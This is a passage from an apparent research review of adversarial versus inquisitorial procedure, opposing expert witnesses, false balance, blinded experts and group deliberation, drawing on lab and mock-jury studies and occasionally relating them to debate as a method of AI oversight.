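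The investigator would search more willingly if they could hide evidence, because if they found good arguments on both sides, they could hide one set and still collect the bonus. But hiding evidence would defeat the purpose of hiring them. The argument also depends on the city paying the investigator by results. If the city could check how hard the investigator had worked, or if the investigator cared about getting the answer right, one person might do as well as two.

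*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) gives a different reason for preferring advocates, which is that a judge can learn from an advocate's silence. This applies even if a neutral investigator knows as much as the parties do on average. Suppose half of all claims are valid. The claimant can prove the truth 90% of the time and the defendant 30% of the time, but each will do so only when it helps them. The investigator can prove the truth 60% of the time and has to guess otherwise, and so is right in 80% of cases.

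With two advocates, the judge can rule against the claimant whenever neither side proves anything, because a claimant with a valid claim would probably have proved it. The judge is then right about every invalid claim and 90% of valid ones, or 95% overall. This advantage depends on the judge knowing which side is better informed. If the judge put the burden of proof on the defendant instead, every valid claim would succeed, but so would 70% of invalid ones, and accuracy would fall to 65%. If both sides could prove the truth 60% of the time, the two procedures in this simple version would be equally accurate.

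### An experiment with an adviser who profits from mistakes

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports the most detailed test of these ideas. In the experiment, 324 university students answered maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Participants gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank without penalty. A control group worked alone.

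In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. These two then advised everyone else to choose "a" or "b", and were free to lie. One adviser gained 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other adviser's payments were the reverse. With a typical 11 participants, each adviser could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. Everyone knew the advisers had opposite interests, but the other participants did not know which adviser gained from correct answers.

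This is cheap talk, and Boudreau and McCubbins predicted that participants would ignore it. They then added rules. In some groups, advisers paid a fine of $15, $5 or $1 for every lie. In others, the experimenters checked the advice, either always or with a 50% chance, and replaced any false statement with the correct answer before passing it on. In some of these groups, advisers caught lying also paid a small fine. In the last two groups, the advisers debated. Each had three turns to give reasons, either free or for $1 a turn, and participants read the transcript before answering.

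The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, after adjusting for the difficulty of the problems and the participants' backgrounds.

| Condition | Advisers telling the truth, compared with competition alone | Correct answers, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone, when the advisers were not both truthful | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
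| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| Certain check | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Certain check and $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Certain check and $2 fine | Always truthful | +60 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check and $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| 50% chance of a check and $2 fine | +35 | +40 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
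| Exchange of reasons at $1 a turn | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

#### Competition alone

The results for competition alone are mixed. Across all problems, participants with two advisers gave significantly more correct answers than those who worked alone, but they earned only about six cents more per problem, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be because the accuracy measure counts a blank as a failure. If advice made people guess instead of leaving a blank, they would get more answers right without earning more on average.

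Most of the benefit came from problems where both advisers told the truth. Participants were 37 percentage points more likely to answer these correctly than problems where at least one adviser lied. They seem to have assumed that advisers who agreed must be right, which worked well because both advisers lied on only two occasions.

But the rule worked only because the hostile adviser sometimes failed to contradict the honest one. An adviser who profits from participants' mistakes should do so every time, and then the two would never agree. Boudreau and McCubbins acknowledge that, in theory, this should happen once people start trusting agreement. Their conclusion that competition "by itself" improves decisions therefore seems too strong, because the improvement depends on the hostile adviser missing an obvious strategy, which a more capable adviser would be less likely to do.

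#### Fines, checks and reasons

Surprisingly, a $1 fine made advisers about as truthful as a $15 fine, even though a hostile adviser could gain up to $5.50 by lying. Checks without fines did not significantly change what advisers said, presumably because being caught cost them nothing. The certain check still helped participants a lot, but only because the experimenters corrected every lie. Courts can rarely do this because judges usually don't know the correct answer, which is why they need witnesses. The 50% check with a $1 fine is closer to a real court, although few lying witnesses face anything close to a 50% chance of punishment.

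The debates are the condition most relevant to AI oversight. The hostile adviser always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so participants never saw the advisers agree. They still did 43 or 44 points better than people working alone. They also did significantly better than people who heard the advisers' answers without reasons, so the reasons themselves must have helped.

Maths problems are an easy case, however, because they have high demonstrability: someone who has the right answer can easily show others that it is right. A participant who could not solve a problem in 60 seconds might still recognise a correct solution on reading it. The advisers also chose many of their reasons from a short list that the experimenters had written, which limited how inventive a liar could be. Every group with advisers had two, so the experiment cannot show whether one adviser giving reasons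 would have done as well. Comparing debate with consultancy is meant to answer that question. A follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that competing testimony on its own did not bring less skilled participants up to the level of more skilled ones.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure compared

Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that their results count against replacing adversarial trials with inquisitorial ones. They did not test an inquisitorial procedure, though other researchers have.

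Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) asked whether the way a case is presented affects a judge who is already biased. Their participants decided whether a man who had injured someone in a fight had acted lawfully. Some first read about similar cases that led them to expect a particular answer. All then heard the same facts, either from two opposing advocates or from a single presenter. Participants' expectations influenced their decisions less when they heard two advocates, perhaps because it is harder to decide early while someone is still arguing the other side.

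This is evidence that adversarial presentation can reduce bias, but the case had no ground truth, so the experiment could not show whether it produces correct verdicts. The single presenter was also a poor substitute for an inquisitorial judge, who questions witnesses and can follow up on whatever seems odd. Everyone heard the same facts, so the experiment left out the search for evidence, on which much of the economic argument depends.

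In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had participants act as lawyers and gather facts about a case, and varied how far those facts favoured one side. Lawyers who represented a single client and found the facts going against them searched harder than neutral investigators did. This protects a party whose good evidence is hard to find, but it may also make a lopsided case look close to the judge.

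Advocates may not have an accurate view of the case. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychological research, playing an adversarial role shifts people's reading of the evidence towards the side they represent. The economic models assume that advocates know which facts hurt them and choose to keep quiet about them. But a lawyer who has come to believe the client may not recognise that a fact is damaging, and so would not know there was anything to disclose or hide.

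Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared how well the two procedures uncover a fact that one party wants to hide. When the fact was entirely private, the inquisitorial procedure, in which a judge questions the parties, uncovered it more often than the adversarial one, which leaves this to the opposing party. The adversarial procedure did better when the opposing party had some information pointing towards the fact.

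This fits the theory well. An opponent who has seen the photographer in the stockroom knows what to ask for and has good reason to insist, but one who doesn't know the photograph exists has no better idea than the judge of what to ask, and may ask less neutrally. Two copies of the same AI model have roughly the same information, so each would usually be in the informed opponent's position. Two systems with different training or access to different documents might not be, and the judge could then have good reason to ask their own questions.

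## Can lay people tell which expert is right?

Opposing experts often give a jury two confident and incompatible answers to a question that no juror could answer alone. The American judge Learned Hand observed in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors cannot judge such matters, and then ask the jurors to judge between the experts. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) gives the recent example of trials over whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer, and one trial judge said there was credible evidence on both sides.

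### Sensitivity and general scepticism

Suppose jurors rate their trust in an expert from 0 to 100. When they hear only one expert, they give sound testimony 70 and unsound testimony 60. An opposing expert could then affect their trust in two quite different ways:

| | Trust in sound testimony | Trust in unsound testimony | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Opposing expert causes general scepticism | 55 | 45 | 10 |
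| Opposing expert increases sensitivity | 70 | 35 | 35 |

General scepticism lowers jurors' trust in sound and unsound arguments alike, so they get no better at telling the two apart. Sensitivity is the ability to trust sound arguments more than unsound ones, so an increase in sensitivity widens the gap in trust between them.

Verdicts alone cannot show which of these has happened. If a juror acts on testimony only when their trust in it reaches 50, general scepticism would lead them to reject the unsound testimony and accept the sound, which looks like better judgement. With a threshold of 58, the same fall in trust would lead them to reject both. To tell the two effects apart, experimenters have to vary the quality of the testimony as well as the presence of an opponent.

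### Opposing experts and cross-examination

American courts depend on jurors to tell sound science from flawed science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court, and said that cross-examination and opposing evidence would limit the harm from any that got through. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews 30 years of research on whether these safeguards work. In one of her studies, trial judges were as willing to admit a flawed psychological study as a sound one. Lawyers did no better, as 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the study, whatever its quality.

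*The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested the Court's assumption about opposing experts. Members of the public read a trial transcript in which the defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some read no reply, some a standard reply from a prosecution expert, and some a reply that addressed the defence expert's methods. Both kinds of reply led to more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was good or poor. Levett and Kovera conclude that the opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of alerting them to flaws.

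Hans notes that the jurors recognised the difference between better and worse research, but that the opposing expert did not help them give that difference more weight. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the result to two mental shortcuts. Jurors who hear experts disagree tend to think that experts say whatever their clients pay for, and that scientists have not settled the question. Both beliefs give jurors as much reason to doubt a sound expert as an unsound one.

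Some opposing experts have done better. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, jurors became more sensitive when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws and explain why these undermined the conclusion. Mitchell and Garrett found in 2021 that a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, either by calling the print too poor to judge or by stating that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the general error rate of fingerprint analysis worked less well. But cancelling out fingerprint evidence is an improvement only if the evidence was weak, and a defence expert might also cancel out evidence from a good print.

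An opposing expert can also supply facts the jury would otherwise lack. Hans describes an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury therefore awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The legal scholar Richard Lempert, who studied this and 12 other complex trials, judged 11 of the 13 verdicts moderately or highly defensible. He blamed the weaker ones largely on lawyers' tactics and confusing verdict forms.

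The results for cross-examination are also mixed. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert found in a 1999 experiment that cross-examination did not help students notice that a study didn't measure what the expert said it measured. In 2019, Chorn and Kovera found that it did not help people recognise an unreliable psychological test either. But in a 2015 experiment by Austin and Kovera, a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors see the problem with a study that had no control group (an untreated group for comparison).

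This pattern may arise because some flaws are easier to demonstrate than others. A lawyer can explain in a sentence why a drug trial needs some patients who do not take the drug, and in a survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults already understood the value of a control group. It takes longer to explain why a questionnaire might not measure what its name suggests. With so few studies, though, other differences between them could also explain the results.

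Real jurors try to engage with the science. Researchers studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about what caused the injury or loss. This shows that jurors attend to the substance, but not that they judge it correctly.

### Skill and difficulty

In their 2009 follow-up to the maths experiment where one of two advisers profited from participants' mistakes, Boudreau and McCubbins used the participants' SAT maths scores to study who benefits from competing experts. They split participants at the median score, so the skilled group had scored at least 680 out of 800 and the less skilled group 660 or below. They classed a problem as easy if more than half of the people working alone had solved it.

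The table gives estimated earnings in cents per problem. Participants could earn at most 50 cents, but a few estimates are higher because they come from a statistical model.

| Condition | Less skilled | Skilled | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two advisers, answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
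| Exchange of reasons at $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Certain check and $2 fine | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |

Less skilled participants earned 12 cents less than skilled ones when they heard only the advisers' answers, and 7 cents less when everyone worked alone.

Boudreau and McCubbins's figures do not support their conclusion that exchanging reasons closed the gap between more and less skilled participants. With reasons, less skilled participants still earned 7 to 11 cents less, a gap at least as large as when they worked alone. Boudreau and McCubbins based their conclusion on the difference no longer being statistically significant, but it lost significance because the estimates were less precise. Reasons raised earnings by 15 to 19 cents in both groups, so they helped both about equally. The $15 fine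 does seem to have closed the gap, presumably because following honest advice takes no mathematical skill.

The results for hard problems are more worrying, because the advisers' reasons helped least where participants most needed advice. On easy problems, participants earned 41 to 45 cents when they read the advisers' reasons and 25 cents when they heard only the answers. On hard problems, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most participants could not follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the advisers accused each other of lying.

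Partial checks may even have done harm. When the experimenters checked the advice only half the time, participants lost money on hard problems, perhaps because they trusted advice that was still often false. But adding a $1 fine to the same check raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, more than participants earned on easy ones. That result is odd enough to suggest that the individual figures are not very reliable.

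### What jurors say to each other about experts

These experiments left out deliberation, which might help if jurors who understand the science can explain it to the rest. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested this in *Individual versus group decision making* with 192 students in 32 juries. Each jury had three members who enjoyed effortful thinking and three who did not, according to a questionnaire completed weeks earlier.

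The juries listened to a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One side's expert presented a study in which PCBs caused cancer in rats, and the other side's presented a study in which they did not. One study was strong, with a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the strong study and gave the two experts similar credentials and fees. They counted a verdict as scientifically accurate if it matched the strong study.

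Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. In half the juries, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case:

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert, before | Weak expert, before | Strong expert, after | Weak expert, after |
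|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the study as well | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Even when the lawyer had exposed the flaws in one expert's study, jurors rated the two experts only 0.07 points apart before discussion. Afterwards the gap was 1.55 points. Trust in the strong expert rose while trust in the weak one fell, so the jurors had become better at telling the experts apart, not more sceptical of both. They also became more confident in the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have found cross-examination ineffective because their jurors never deliberated.

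Discussion helped less when the lawyer had attacked only the expert's credentials and fees. In that case, jurors who disliked effortful thinking became somewhat less accurate after discussion, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Jurors who enjoyed effortful thinking showed no such drop.

#### An unexpected result for groups

The juries had to reach a unanimous verdict within half an hour, and only 13 of the 32 agreed on the accurate one. About 20% ran out of time, which implies that 12 or 13 unanimously chose the inaccurate verdict, which matched the weak study. But the jurors' private answers after the discussion averaged about 17 on a scale from 1 (certain of the inaccurate verdict) to 22 (certain of the accurate one), which is surprisingly high if so many juries had agreed on the inaccurate verdict.

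Salerno and colleagues transcribed the discussions and classified 1,642 comments about the experts. Of these, 80% were about the content of the testimony, such as the missing control group. Another 14% were about the experts themselves. For example, one juror argued that one of the experts usually testified for companies, which could pay more.

Juries that spent more of their time on the experts' credentials and fees reached the accurate verdict more often. This benefit appeared only where the cross-examination had exposed the weak study's flaws, and it came from jurors who had favoured the accurate verdict before the discussion. The more these jurors talked about the experts themselves, the more persuasive the other jurors found them. Jurors who favoured the inaccurate verdict became less persuasive when they did the same.

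Salerno and colleagues attribute this to the need for a unanimous verdict. A juror who understands why the control group matters must still persuade others who cannot follow the point or do not care about it. Remarks about an expert's fees are easier to grasp, so adding some to a mainly scientific argument may help persuade these jurors.

The evidence for this is weak. With only 32 juries, the link between such comments and accurate verdicts was barely significant (p = 0.048), and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Salerno and colleagues also counted comments instead of assigning jurors to make them, so juries that were already leaning towards the strong expert may have felt freer to criticise the other one. The researchers call the study exploratory.

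Even if the effect is real, it is not very reassuring. The experimenters had designed the credentials and fees so that they did not indicate which study was better, so accurate jurors were persuading others with points that had no bearing on the truth. A more skilful juror could presumably have used the same points against the strong expert, so Salerno and colleagues seem too confident in seeing "no danger" that such points would help jurors on the wrong side.

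### False balance

When two experts disagree, their profession may be evenly split, or almost everyone in it may agree with one of them. A jury that hears one expert from each side cannot tell which is the case. Giving equal time to unequal evidence is called false balance, and most research on it concerns journalism. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson points out that trials have the same problem, because calling two opposed experts always overrepresents the minority view.

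*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether people can correct for this when they know how many experts are on each side. The main experiment used real surveys of leading American economists. In one survey question, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. They were divided on other questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

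All 393 participants saw these percentages for one question. Some also read a short comment from an economist on each side, and knew that the researchers had picked one comment from each side. The participants then estimated how much the economists agreed. Those who had read the comments distinguished less clearly between questions with a consensus and questions without one. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the consensus questions to guide government policy.

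The comments reduced perceived agreement mainly on the consensus questions and had little effect on the divided ones. This is worse than general scepticism, because confidence fell most where it was most justified. Koehler suggests several reasons. People may forget that the dissenter was chosen for dissenting, their estimates may move towards an even split when they see two positions, or seeing conflict may make them less certain in general.

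The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement, but few audiences see an exact count of expert opinion, and jurors almost never do. In a similar experiment with film reviews, the effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. Koehler asked people what experts believed, not what they themselves believed, and did not use questions on which people already had strong views. Earlier studies found a similar effect on perceptions of expert opinion about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can also lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

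Some Australian and Canadian courts use a procedure that might reduce the problem. The two experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together on the disputed points and question each other. This can stop a jury from thinking the experts disagree about everything, but it does not show how many of their colleagues would agree with each of them.

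### Experts who do not know who hired them

Experts' judgements may also shift towards the side that pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous the same offenders were. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for an effect of this kind.

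*Blind Expertise* (Robertson, 2010) proposes a remedy in which an intermediary, rather than either side, picks the expert. A lawyer sends the facts of the case to the intermediary, who chooses a qualified expert without revealing which side is asking. The expert writes an opinion, and the lawyer then decides whether to use it in court.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the two was a blinded expert. The researchers had written the case so that the doctor was negligent, but only 46% of jurors who saw two ordinary experts found negligence. A blinded expert for either side roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that side. Starting from 46%, this implies that about 63% would find negligence with a blinded expert for the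 patient, and about 30% with one for the doctor.

Blinding therefore made experts more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. Jurors were responding to how the expert had been recruited, not to the content of the testimony. Blinding would make verdicts more accurate only if blinded experts are right more often than ordinary ones, which the experiment could not test because the researchers decided at random which expert to blind. A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), found that blinded experts also seemed more credible to juries that deliberated. In a mock criminal trial, blinded experts helped the defence but not the prosecution.

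Blinded experts can be expected to be right more often, for a reason that also bears on false balance. Suppose nine out of ten qualified experts would side with the patient, and each party asks for one blinded opinion. The patient will get a favourable opinion 90% of the time and the doctor 10%. Only the patient will have a blinded expert to call in 81% of cases, and only the doctor will in 1%. In the remaining 18%, both or neither will have one. A jury that sees a blinded expert on only one side can therefore be fairly sure which side most experts would support, even if it cannot follow the medicine.

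This works only if each side asks once. A doctor who could ask ten times would have a 65% chance of finding a favourable expert. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for lawyers, addresses this by having the intermediary certify that it consulted only one expert. But a lawyer who dislikes the blinded opinion can discard it and hire an ordinary expert, and the other side will usually never learn that the blinded opinion existed.

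## When does group discussion correct errors, and when does it spread them?

In the mock trial about PCBs, discussion helped jurors tell the better expert from the worse one, yet only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. In other experiments, some groups solved problems that almost none of their members could solve alone, while others settled on one answer when their members' combined knowledge favored another. Much of the difference comes from how much support a correct member needs before the others accept the answer.

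### How many correct members a group needs

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied this using decision schemes, which are rules that predict a group's answer from the answers its members held before they talked. Under "truth wins", the group adopts the right answer if even one member has it. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must have it, and under majority rule, more than half must.

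Suppose each member of a five-person group has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. All five are wrong with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so at least one is right 83% of the time. Exactly one is right with probability 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 0.360, so two or more are right 47% of the time. Exactly two are right with probability 10 × 0.3² × 0.7³, or 0.309, so three or more are right 16% of the time. The same group therefore reaches the right answer 83%, 47% or 16% of the time, depending on whether it needs one, two or three correct members to do so.

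| Each member is right | One correct member is enough | It takes two | It takes a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 97% | 84% |

A group that decides by majority rule does worse than a single member whenever its members are right less than half the time, as Condorcet's theorem implies. If one correct member is enough for the group to reach the right answer, the group always does better than a single member.

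Which scheme a group follows depends largely on demonstrability, for which Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions in 1986. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, in which the answer can be proved. It must have enough information to prove it. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when someone explains it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

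These conditions may explain why Ellsworth's mock juries corrected their mistakes about the facts but not about the law. A juror who remembered where the coroner found the razor could remind the others, and some of them would remember it too, but one who had understood the judge's instructions had less with which to show the others they were wrong. Juries mostly follow the majority scheme when reaching a verdict, since the first-ballot majority wins about nine times out of ten.

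### When a correct member can prove it

The clearest gains from discussion appear on a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

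People working alone solve the puzzle 10% to 20% of the time. When the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% of them solved it, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). This is slightly better than predicted by "truth wins", the idea that a group solves the puzzle if any member starts with the right answer. At 10% to 20% individual accuracy, only 41% to 67% of five-person groups would have such a member, so some groups probably worked out the answer together. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

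#### Arguments or confidence?

The member who is right may persuade the group with a good argument, or only because people who are right tend to sound more confident. If confidence is the reason, that would be a problem for any procedure that relies on discussion, since a confident member who is wrong would persuade the group just as easily.

Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of an argument from the effect of the speaker's confidence by removing signs of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students who had the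 wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

A larger online experiment used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The right answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, the pair in question is Linda and Patrick, and if she isn't, it is Paul and Linda. Most people say it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave that answer, 65 switched after reading the argument for yes, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 who began with the right answer gave it up. People who were very sure of their wrong answer switched as often as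 those who were less sure.

Trouche and colleagues also tested whether people were responding to an argument's logic or only to how it sounded. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of 26 people accepted the argument that was now unsound. This is sensitivity in the sense used for expert witnesses, and it is much stronger than any jurors showed when judging scientific testimony.

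In face-to-face groups of three to five students, accuracy on the Linda puzzle rose from 22% before discussion to 63% afterwards. All 11 groups in which somebody began with the right answer adopted it, including five in which one person had to persuade everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started out wrong. Three other groups found the right answer although nobody had started with it. Of the 55 people in successful groups, 31 then solved two new versions alone, including one with a different answer, so most had understood the argument rather than just gone along with it.

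#### Where proof runs out

Trouche and colleagues chose these puzzles because arguments were especially likely to settle them, so the results show what people can do under good conditions. Confidence mattered more in a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Other researchers have found that people who alone have the right answer often keep quiet if they are unsure of it, so they don't meet Laughlin's condition that the correct member must be willing to explain.

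Trouche and colleagues saw something similar among 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member reached the right answer. On a third, about a stamp collector's profit from a series of trades, only 8 of 13 did. Children who gave the tempting wrong answer to that problem were about as confident as those who were right. The correct children had good reasons for their answer, but they may have found it hard to explain exactly where a confident classmate's reasoning went wrong.

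Discussion can also do harm when nobody in the group has the concepts that a proof requires, even if its members are good at recognising sound arguments. In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sharona Druyan, children gave more wrong answers after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children may have been following the better arguments, since the wrong answer was more reasonable to anyone without the idea of angular speed. Many mistaken theories in the history of physics also had good arguments behind them.

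### When members can only compare what they believe

Many questions of fact have a definite answer that nobody in the group can prove. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge statements about politics and general knowledge, such as whether the American public debt more than doubled under Ronald Reagan. Groups of five voted by majority on whether each statement was true, and every member earned a dollar if the group was right. Some groups could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes.

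Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of participants leaned toward the correct answer before the group stage, and hard if fewer than 40% did. The table shows the share of correct votes and correct group decisions.

| | Votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Votes after chat | Group decisions after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
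| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, chatting made individual votes more accurate but group decisions less accurate. In the silent groups, members were right 77% of the time and majorities 92% of the time, as the jury theorem predicts for five independent voters. Chatting raised members' accuracy to 81%, which would have raised the majority's to 95% if their votes had still been independent. But members mostly voted the same way after chatting, so the majority was right only 83% of the time, little more often than a single member.

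Losing that independence does no harm on hard statements, because individuals are usually wrong about them and a majority vote of independent members would be wrong even more often. The chat also made individuals more accurate on these statements, raising correct votes from 33% to 44%. The transcripts show participants sharing facts and reasoning together, especially on difficult statements. Still, the groups fell far short of "truth wins", where a group answers correctly whenever at least one member does. With individuals right a third of the time, about 86% of groups would contain at least one correct member, but only 44% of groups got the answer right. A correct member may be unable to persuade the others, since a student who remembers that the debt doubled can't prove it in a three-minute chat.

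Across all the statements, chatting raised group accuracy from 53% to 60%. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by difficulty only after collecting the data, and they describe that part of the analysis as exploratory. A real group would also find it hard to follow the resulting advice, which would be to vote without talking on easy questions and talk first on hard ones, because people who are wrong often think the question is easy.

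#### Detecting lies

Lie detection is another task with little demonstrability, because no single behaviour reliably reveals a lie. In 2015, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago showed people videos of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth. Some participants judged alone and others discussed each video in groups of three. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that groups were right up to 62% of the time and individuals up to 54%. Business Standard (2015) reports that in another of the experiments, groups scored 53.2% and individuals 48.7%.

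If three people are each right 54% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 56% of the time. The groups scored 62%, which suggests that discussion added something. Klein and Epley also found that combining individual judgements without discussion brought no improvement. But if one correct member had been enough to make the whole group right, a pattern called "truth wins", groups would have scored about 90%. Their actual score was much closer to what majority rule would produce, and Epley calls the effects of discussion small and variable.

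The groups were better at spotting lies but no better at recognising truthful statements. This looks like a small gain in the ability to tell lies from truth, because if discussion had only made people more suspicious, they would have done worse on the truthful speakers. *Thinking together* found a similar benefit for news stories. Participants recognised fake news better after a brief group discussion than before it, and better than when they had extra time to think alone.

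#### Estimating numbers

Groups do better when members can offer each other a way of working out the answer, even if they can't prove it. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered eight questions alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

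Averaging many separate guesses reduces error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In a study by Navajas and colleagues, the average of everyone's first answers had about half the error of a typical individual answer. But the average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five separate guesses, so the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups' answers.

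Having a second chance to think explains little of this. On questions the groups did not discuss, averaging people's second answers reduced error by less than 3% compared with averaging their first. The groups also did more than combine their first guesses. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules for combining those guesses, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident members, and the real groups beat all of them. In a follow-up laboratory study of 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their answers, though people may not be the best judges of how they reached agreement.

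When a group estimates the number of goals in a football tournament, one member might suggest multiplying the number of matches by the usual goals per match. The others can see that this is better than guessing. The task therefore has partial demonstrability, meaning that members can show that one method is better than another even though they can't show that an answer is right.

Discussion also brought answers within each group closer together and pushed the answers of different groups further apart. When Navajas and colleagues averaged one revised answer from each of several groups, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of answers from fewer groups. Members of one group tend to make the same mistake, but groups that never met make different mistakes, which can cancel out. A court or company with 20 people to consult on a question of this kind would do better to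 form four separate groups than one large one.

### Facts that never come up

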